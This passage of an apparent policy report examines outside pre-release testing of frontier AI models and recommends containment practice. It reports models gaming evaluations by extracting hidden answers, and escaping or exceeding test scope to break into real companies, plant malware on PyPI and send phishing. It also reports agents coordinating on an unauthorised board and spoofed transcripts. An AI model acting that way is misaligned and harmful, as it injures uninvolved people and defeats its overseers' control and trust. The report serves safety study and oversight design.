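For that earlier report, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI also shared other benchmark scores for Sol and told METR about incidents during the model's internal use. The list doesn't include fine-tuning or token probabilities, so access to the model itself was roughly AL1.

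METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating.

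| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

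METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. That judgement seems reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own evidence, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication.

The weakness was in the tasks, so deeper access to the model probably wouldn't have fixed the measurement. METR would have needed tasks without shortcuts, or time to remove the shortcuts it found and rerun the tasks. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which a partner can check only by changing them and repeating the test.

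Cheating is even harder to judge in a cyber test, where the model is supposed to find unintended ways into a system. A model that reads the flag from a badly protected log file may have cheated, or may have done what a good attacker would do. The partner has to read the records to decide, and the decision can greatly change the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

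### What gets lost in 48 hours

A deadline as short as Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours still allows many runs, because computers can run many attempts at once, but it leaves people much less time to read them. If there were 3,000 runs and a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each, reading them all would take 750 hours, or 50 hours each for a team of 15. These numbers are invented, but 15 people would be a large share of Irregular's staff. In practice the team would read a sample chosen with software. Irregular says that manual review is still necessary but can't handle the volume alone, and that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that the test allows.

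A short deadline also leaves little time for repairs. If the harness cuts off long outputs, someone has to notice, fix it and start again. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of the model's abilities, but can't design new methods, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests. Two or three days may be enough to run well-tested scenarios on a model much like the last one, but they are not enough for a model that behaves in a new way, as Sol did.

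Four weeks of access may also delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in that time that the partner's results no longer apply. One solution is to give the partner three weeks with an early checkpoint and several days with the final one.

### How many attempts are enough

A model that can carry out an attack may still fail most of the time. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5% of the time, that chance is 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty.

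| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, the partner would probably miss an attack that succeeds 5% of the time. Even a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about 5% of the time. By the same standard, fifty failures in fifty attempts would rule out only success rates above about 6%.

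A 5% success rate can matter because an attacker can try again. If an attempt costs $100, the average cost of one success is $2,000, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports give the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. A 5% rate is less alarming when a failed attempt would alert the target, because the attacker may get only one or two tries.

Even thousands of simulations can leave few attempts at each thing the partner wants to test. Suppose a partner splits 3,000 simulations equally between the new model and a baseline. With 30 scenarios, the new model's 1,500 simulations allow 50 attempts at each, or ten for each of five combinations of prompt and tools. An attack that works 5% of the time with every combination has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If it works with only one combination, the chance falls to 40%,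 and a partner that sees no success may report that the model lacks the ability.

Testing in rounds is better. The partner can start with ten attempts at every scenario, read the records, and use the rest of the budget on the scenarios where the model got furthest. This takes longer, because someone has to read the first round's records before the second round can start. More attempts won't help if the model is failing because of a poor harness.

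### The developer's risks

The developer also has reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a real attack. Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

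Developers can probably manage most aspects of partner access with methods from other industries. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the partner uses it through an API. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each person did. This work takes staff time, though a single liaison can save the partner from having to contact several teams. The developer and partner also have to agree in the contract who keeps the test environment isolated.

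Cutting the engagement from four weeks to three days would save staff time but probably wouldn't make theft of the model much less likely. That risk depends more on how many people and machines can reach the model and how well the partner protects them. A partner with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target.

METR described its precautions in February 2026, in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can use an unreleased model or see its outputs. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date.

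In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server running AI agents, and a fault in the researcher's AI-written app had silently turned off the login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many tokens and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived. That kind of key also had no option to set a spending limit.

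In early May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They made heavy use of AI agents to probe its public systems, and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data open to queries through its public website. The data was supposed to come only from public models, but some came from sensitive ones. The attackers briefly probed this opening, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid them a bounty.

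METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. Most of the evidence is METR's own, though a security firm, Calif, confirmed its findings on the first incident. The separation between projects seems to have worked in March, because the researcher whose server the attackers entered had no access to unreleased models. In May, METR was partly lucky. Its written rules were stricter than those of many small organisations, but one failure began on a personal server and the other with data in the wrong database. A developer that checked only METR's policies and certificate could have missed both problems.

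Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because of its cyber abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed person, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day the model was announced. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

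Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group that gained access used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't identify the vendor as an evaluation partner, so the case is evidence about the risk from contractors in general.

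About 40 companies had permission to use Mythos, and a security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Five or six evaluators would add very little to that number. But evaluators often get a model before anyone else outside the developer, and with its safeguards removed, so a leak from them could do more harm.

A developer can reduce the danger without shortening the test. It can issue keys that work only from approved machines and expire when the engagement ends. It can limit the helpful-only version to the people who need it. It can also watch for unusual use and set a spending limit, which METR had no way to do for its stolen key.

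## How partner-run tests reached real companies in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an in-house test and broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests to see whether any Claude model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Staff found suspicious records that day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July, they had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation.

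The review covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. All six were capture-the-flag challenges in environments that Irregular had built. In each one, Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models had their usual safety training but ran without classifiers. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, although it could not reach one of the organisations at first. The other two hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

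### What the models did when the targets looked real

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and the same scenario, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It copied user data in bulk, read chat histories and deleted an account. In all four runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

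Claude Mythos 5 had a different fictional company to attack. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, hoping the target would install it. To open an account there, it went through many real websites and tried unsuccessfully to find money for a phone number. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. PyPI removed the software within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

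An unreleased research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

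In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models attacked because Anthropic had asked them to attack something, and they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

### A fourth incident and a second explanation

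The AI agent Anthropic used to search its records in July missed some of them. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, saying only that the same partner had built the test. SecurityWeek names the partner as Irregular.

The model in that run was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a way onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's machine, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

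Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depends on a Claude model judging the behaviour of other Claude models.

By September Anthropic had also changed its mind about the cause. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, by continuing the task when this could do harm.

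The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The researchers also restarted the model from points in the recorded run after editing what it could see. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before it settled on the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

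The same method makes the research model's decision to stop look less encouraging. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued much longer.

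Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to attack, while Mythos 5 mostly carried on regardless of the evidence. When researchers paused the record and questioned Opus 4.7, 89% of its answers stated that the company was real, and 75% stated that the model had permission to enter the system. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

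These experiments are limited because each replay starts from a run that has already gone wrong, and AI graders classified most of the answers. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could complete only by leaving the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In these runs, the models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

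### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests, eight days after OpenAI's own disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, and one of them attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

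Meta confirmed in the same week that one of its models had been involved in an incident at Irregular. Asked whether any other customers had the same problem, Irregular told Martin that it couldn't "go into further details". In September another customer, Google, confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that the same issue had caused the breaches at all four developers and that it had told them about it in late July.

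| Developer and model | Occurred | Found | Who told whom | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Not stated for Irregular; Anthropic told the affected party after finding the incident | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April onwards | 23–24 July | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
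| OpenAI: model not named | May, according to Constantin | Not stated | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta: model not named | May, according to Constantin | Not stated | Irregular told Meta in late July | First week of August |
| Google: Gemini | May | Not stated | Irregular told Google in late July | 18 September |

Constantin dates the incidents as a whole to May and says Irregular informed all four developers. Neither claim can be right for Anthropic, which reports incidents from January and April and says it told Irregular. Irregular supports Anthropic on the second point in its postmortem, where it says it contained the problem after working on it with a customer. Most likely, Anthropic found the fault, and Irregular then checked its records for other customers and told them.

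The disclosures add up to about nine affected organisations, not counting the other systems that ran Mythos 5's software. The true number may be lower because models from more than one developer attacked the site with the matching name. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in that company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

### What caused the breaches

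Every breach required one fault, an open internet connection. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models got out in different ways. Opus 4.7's machine had direct access, Mythos 5 used credentials it found in the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines. The early Opus 4.6 had found that last route in January, months before Anthropic or Irregular knew it existed.

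Anthropic's false statement in the prompt that there was no internet made things worse, because it gave a model that saw a real website some reason to think the site was fake. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The later experiments partly support this, but they also suggest that a single statement could lose its effect. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope right before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. Its run in the incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so most of them would have come long after a statement made at the start. Such a statement might still work better than these figures suggest, because the model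 would read it before committing to a plan.

Irregular has described the matching name more fully than any other fault. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company doesn't share a name with a real one, but this domain was not widely known and they missed it. The matching name explains why Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model chose that site, but not how they could reach it. The name had nothing to do with what Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

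Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person would have had time to step in after an alarm. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. For the most part, its only layer of defence was the way the environment was configured.

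Two of the models also had tasks they could no longer complete. The research model had lost its target after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit. This matters because, in replays where researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Anthropic traces part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a training choice. It trained one version of the model on exercises that teach it to accept failure when something legitimately blocks a task, and another version without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. Irregular had no part in that decision. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less well aligned than newer models.

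### One issue or several?

Irregular wrote in its 14 August postmortem that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue. Anthropic had already described three different scenarios, and its January incident involved a fourth challenge.

The companies may disagree partly because they were counting different things. Irregular focused on the scenario with the matching name, which involved several of its customers and could well account for most of what happened at those companies. All of the incidents also involved internet access that Irregular hadn't meant to provide, so "one issue" is a fair description of the general fault. But only Opus 4.7 was working on the scenario with the matching name, so Anthropic's incidents can't fairly be described as "a single evaluation scenario". Elsewhere in the same post,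 Irregular refers to several "issues" and attributes most of them to internet access controls.

Critics thought Irregular's wording minimised what had happened. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of "marketing spin" and of making several break-ins sound like a single incident, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular also didn't give the total number of incidents. It said they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't estimate the total without knowing how many simulations there were. That rate would mean fewer than five incidents in 50,000 simulations, or fewer than fifty in 500,000.

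Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing, but Google didn't confirm its breaches for another five weeks. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, so it should have known in August that Google was one of the relevant customers. A later passage in the post refers to only "some of the relevant parties", which is closer to what happened.

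The two companies also disagree about what the incidents show about the models. Irregular thinks its main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site had weak security and most advanced models would have found it easy to exploit. That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's findings about their behaviour, because the research model stopped after recognising a real company and Opus 4.7 did not. An Irregular spokesperson told Martin that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", although Anthropic says Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to get its software onto PyPI.

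Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a further explanation in November, blaming human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that because of a misunderstanding the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests". He called the fix "very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it the same day. Time pressure could explain a setting missed before one release, but it is a weaker explanation for a fault present in both January and May, because Irregular had several chances to notice it in between.

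The nature of the misunderstanding also remains unclear. Anthropic describes it as one between itself and Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the environment would work. OpenAI describes only a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. Someone at Irregular may have deliberately left internet access on for realism, as the firm does in some tests, without Anthropic understanding this. Or both companies may have wanted the environment closed, and someone set it up wrongly. Outsiders can't tell which, because Lahav had disclosed few technical details, as Bloomberg noted in November.

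### Two failures without Irregular

One of AISI's own tests went wrong in late July 2026. It began on 25 July on AISI's cyber ranges, with the classifiers off. In this case, AISI intentionally gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

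AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence of harm from it. According to Martin, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project, and sent phishing emails to the project's developers.

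It is harder to blame the Irregular incidents on the false prompt alone, because Mythos 5 attacked real people in a test where the tester had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic planned a separate assessment of those transcripts, which may show whether the model again persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. AISI also caught its incident much sooner than Anthropic, which took more than six months to find the January one. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

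In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so a correct configuration would not have been enough to stop them. The incident involved no outside partner and no open connection. METR spent six days on site investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so investigators can't always trust the records.

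OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked. As with Anthropic, the early explanation of the models' motives changed after further review of the evidence. Although OpenAI controlled the models, the environment and the staff, the breach was more elaborate than anything reported from Irregular's tests.

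### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

Almost everything known about the Claude runs comes from Anthropic, which had an interest first in blaming the environment and later in showing that its newer models behave better. To its credit, Anthropic was harsher on itself in its September account than in its July one, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check its analysis. An outside investigation could still check the parts of Anthropic's account that readers can't, such as the search for other incidents and the explanation based on training.

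METR's agreement with Anthropic, signed by 9 September, covers all four incidents. The initial eight weeks would have ended in early November, but Anthropic said METR could have as much time as it needed. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). As of December 2026, METR does not appear to have released findings on the four incidents.

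According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of this kind to establish the conditions in which the models acted, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training. Anthropic has tried to answer most of these questions about its own models, but it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

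In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases of Claude models acting on outside organisations' websites in ways it hadn't intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder case through a police website, and other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones and said they had minimal real-world effects. In response, it restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. The article doesn't connect any of these cases to Irregular or another evaluation partner.

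## Keeping outside tests isolated, and who is responsible

In the tests that went wrong at Irregular, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the network. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the fault sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the models did. Testers had switched those safeguards off on purpose, so the tests depended on isolation to prevent such actions. *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) describes isolation as a primary safeguard rather than a backstop.

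### Who owns each control

Before the first run, the developer and the partner should agree on one written description of the test. It should list the systems the model may attack, the actions it may take and every existing network connection. It should also name a person responsible for each control, because otherwise each organisation may assume the other is handling it. Someone at the other organisation should then check that person's work.

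| Control | Usual owner | What the other organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Partner | Reads the results of the connection test |
| Fictional names and addresses | Partner | Searches for the names itself |
| Prompt | Whoever writes it, often the developer | Compares it with the real setup |
| Model version and safeguards | Developer | Confirms which version it received |
| Live monitoring | Whoever runs the harness | Sets off a test alarm |
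| Stopping the runs | Both | Tries its own switch before the test |

Who is responsible depends on the type of engagement. When AISI tests on its own ranges and the developer supplies only the model, AISI is responsible for almost everything in the table. The developer can still ask to see the network plan before it hands over a model without classifiers.

Irregular plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and assumptions. This should prevent another misunderstanding about whether an environment has internet access. Documentation won't reveal a connection that Irregular and the customer both wrongly believe is closed, so someone also has to test the network.

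### Checks before the first run

The simplest test of isolation is a script that tries to reach several outside addresses and reports whether any respond. The partner should own those addresses so that the test doesn't send traffic to strangers.

The partner needs to run the script on the target machines as well as the model's starting machine, and try every credential in the scenario. In Anthropic's incidents, a script run only on the starting machine would have found Opus 4.7's direct connection, but probably not the routes through target machines or through credentials in the exercise.

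Anthropic now also asks partners to have the model itself look for a way out of the test environment. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Ideally, this happens inside a second isolated environment. The exercise could find weaknesses that a script would miss, including unknown software flaws like the one OpenAI's models used to reach Hugging Face. But a failed escape doesn't prove that the environment is secure, because the model may find a route on the next try.

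Under the same rules, the environment's only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the partner should store the API keys outside the environment so that a model that takes over every machine in the exercise still can't steal them.

Irregular checked its fictional company's name when it built the scenario, and now plans to repeat the check before each run because people register new domains all the time. A partner could also register the name, which costs little and stops anyone else from using it, but similar names would remain a problem. In one run, according to Irregular, a model moved on to another site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

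The prompt has to match the real setup. Anthropic wants partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false.

Partners also need to confirm that the model can complete the task without leaving the agreed scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes some runs in which an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Making the task solvable reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since some agents went out of scope even with the right instructions.

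### How many alarms are real

Even with these checks, somebody has to watch the runs. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, six of them bad. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only 6 of its 1,416 alarms, or 0.4%, would be real. The table shows how these numbers change with a better monitor, assuming a person needs 15 minutes to review each alarm.

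| Sound runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to review all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% | 354 hours |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% | 37 hours |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% | 5 hours |

Even the 1% rate is hard to achieve in a long test. If a run has 500 actions and the monitor checks each one separately, it can wrongly flag only about one action in 50,000 if no more than 1% of runs are to have a false alarm.

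Monitoring is harder in attack tests because almost everything the model does looks suspicious. Scanning for weak machines and collecting passwords should raise an alarm on an ordinary company network, but in a cyber evaluation they are the task, so existing tools flag most of what the model is allowed to do. Irregular says the real incidents usually came late, after hundreds of turns. To distinguish them from permitted activity, the monitor needs the scope of that particular exercise. Anthropic therefore asks partners to provide it, and to have the monitor check the model's reasoning and network traffic as well as its actions.

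False alarms can also distort the result. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. If it wrongly ended 1% of runs, a disproportionate share would probably be runs in which the model tried something inventive. Counting those as failures would make the model look weaker than it is. The tester should read every run the monitor ended and repeat any it ended by mistake.

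An alarm is much more likely to be real when bad runs are common. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. On those 122 runs, the monitor in the example would have raised ten real alarms and about one false one, so roughly 90% would have been real. This doesn't justify leaving the connection open, because the internet access that made bad runs more likely also put more people at risk.

A partner can monitor a sealed test environment far more simply than one with open internet access. Nothing inside a sealed environment has a legitimate reason to contact an outside address other than the model's API, so software can flag any other connection attempt without judging whether the traffic looks like an attack.

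Checking isolation first also takes less time. Suppose the 141,006 runs used 300 different configurations and an engineer spent half an hour on each (the last two numbers are invented). That would take 150 hours, less than half the time needed to review the alarms at a 1% false alarm rate. A script could then repeat the basic connection test before every run with almost no extra work. Checking beforehand can also prevent the harm, whereas AISI's alarm came three days after its agents began acting out of scope. The alarm came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor designed for the evaluation itself.

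### Stopping a run

The two organisations should agree in advance on what ends a run. The obvious condition is contact with a system outside the scope. Others are a target going offline, a monitor failing, and the model writing that a system seems to be real. The model should also have a working command for giving up.

Each organisation can have its own way to stop a test. The partner can shut down the machines, and the developer can refuse requests to the model. Neither step removes what the model has already left on the internet. One of AISI's agents left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to clean up.

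In October 2026 three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should plan to shut agents down when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies also suggest placing decoys outside an agent's permitted area that raise an alarm if the agent touches them. Before restarting, operators should check that every control works. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they can do this by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

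### Records and notice afterwards

Anthropic found its January incident in August. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence, so a year is a more sensible minimum for keeping them. The logs also have to be stored where the model can't alter them.

A commentary in SC Media recommends that the partner keep a dated record of every run. The record would show the version of the environment or harness, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, and whether other customers shared the same infrastructure. A partner that discovers a fault months later could then look up which runs had it, rather than reconstruct the history by hand, perhaps after some of the logs have been lost.

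The commentary also proposes two contract terms. One would require the partner to notify a customer about a serious fault in any environment used for that customer's runs, even if the fault was found in another customer's test. The other would give the customer the right to have its past runs checked against the faulty configuration. Smaller customers would benefit most because they have less influence over a partner than a company like OpenAI does. The terms would have applied in July, when Anthropic found a fault that also affected Irregular's other customers.

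The contract also needs deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. According to OpenAI, AISI detected its agents' activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. But the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. That count includes the time before anyone noticed the breach.

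It is reasonable to expect the partner and the developer to notify each other within one day, because other customers may be running the same faulty environment. Affected outsiders should hear within a few days, even if the first notice is incomplete. SC Media's commentary suggests that a notice to customers include the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any known outside activity and the evidence still missing.

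The rule for when to give notice should be simple. The federal practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. A company could dispute whether that covers a model that was told to attack a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. A contract can avoid this dispute by requiring notice of any contact with a system outside the agreed scope, whatever the cause.

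The records may be sensitive because they contain the partner's secret tasks and the reasoning of the developer's unreleased model. Irregular wants companies to agree before an incident on how they will share transcripts. Otherwise, lawyers may still be negotiating access while an affected company tries to find out what the model took.

### The dispute over internet access

Irregular and AISI both want some tests to include internet access, because real attackers have it. An attacker's model could look up a newly published flaw or download a tool. If testers never allow this, they may miss a dangerous ability, and the developer may release the model with weak protections. That could do much more harm than one badly contained test. In November, Bloomberg reported that Irregular's chief executive and AISI were both still arguing for controlled access.

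The main argument against running these tests without network restrictions is that outsiders never agreed to take part. A company that hires people to test its security gives permission first. The volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had given no permission and could not have known that a government test was the cause. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the incident, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions.

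An open letter with 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to disconnect models with cyberattack abilities from the internet by default, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). If a model stays connected, the signatories want its permissions to reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict.

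The letter asks for isolation by default rather than a ban on internet access, and AISI now says that testers must justify that access each time, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They may still disagree about how often the benefit justifies the risk.

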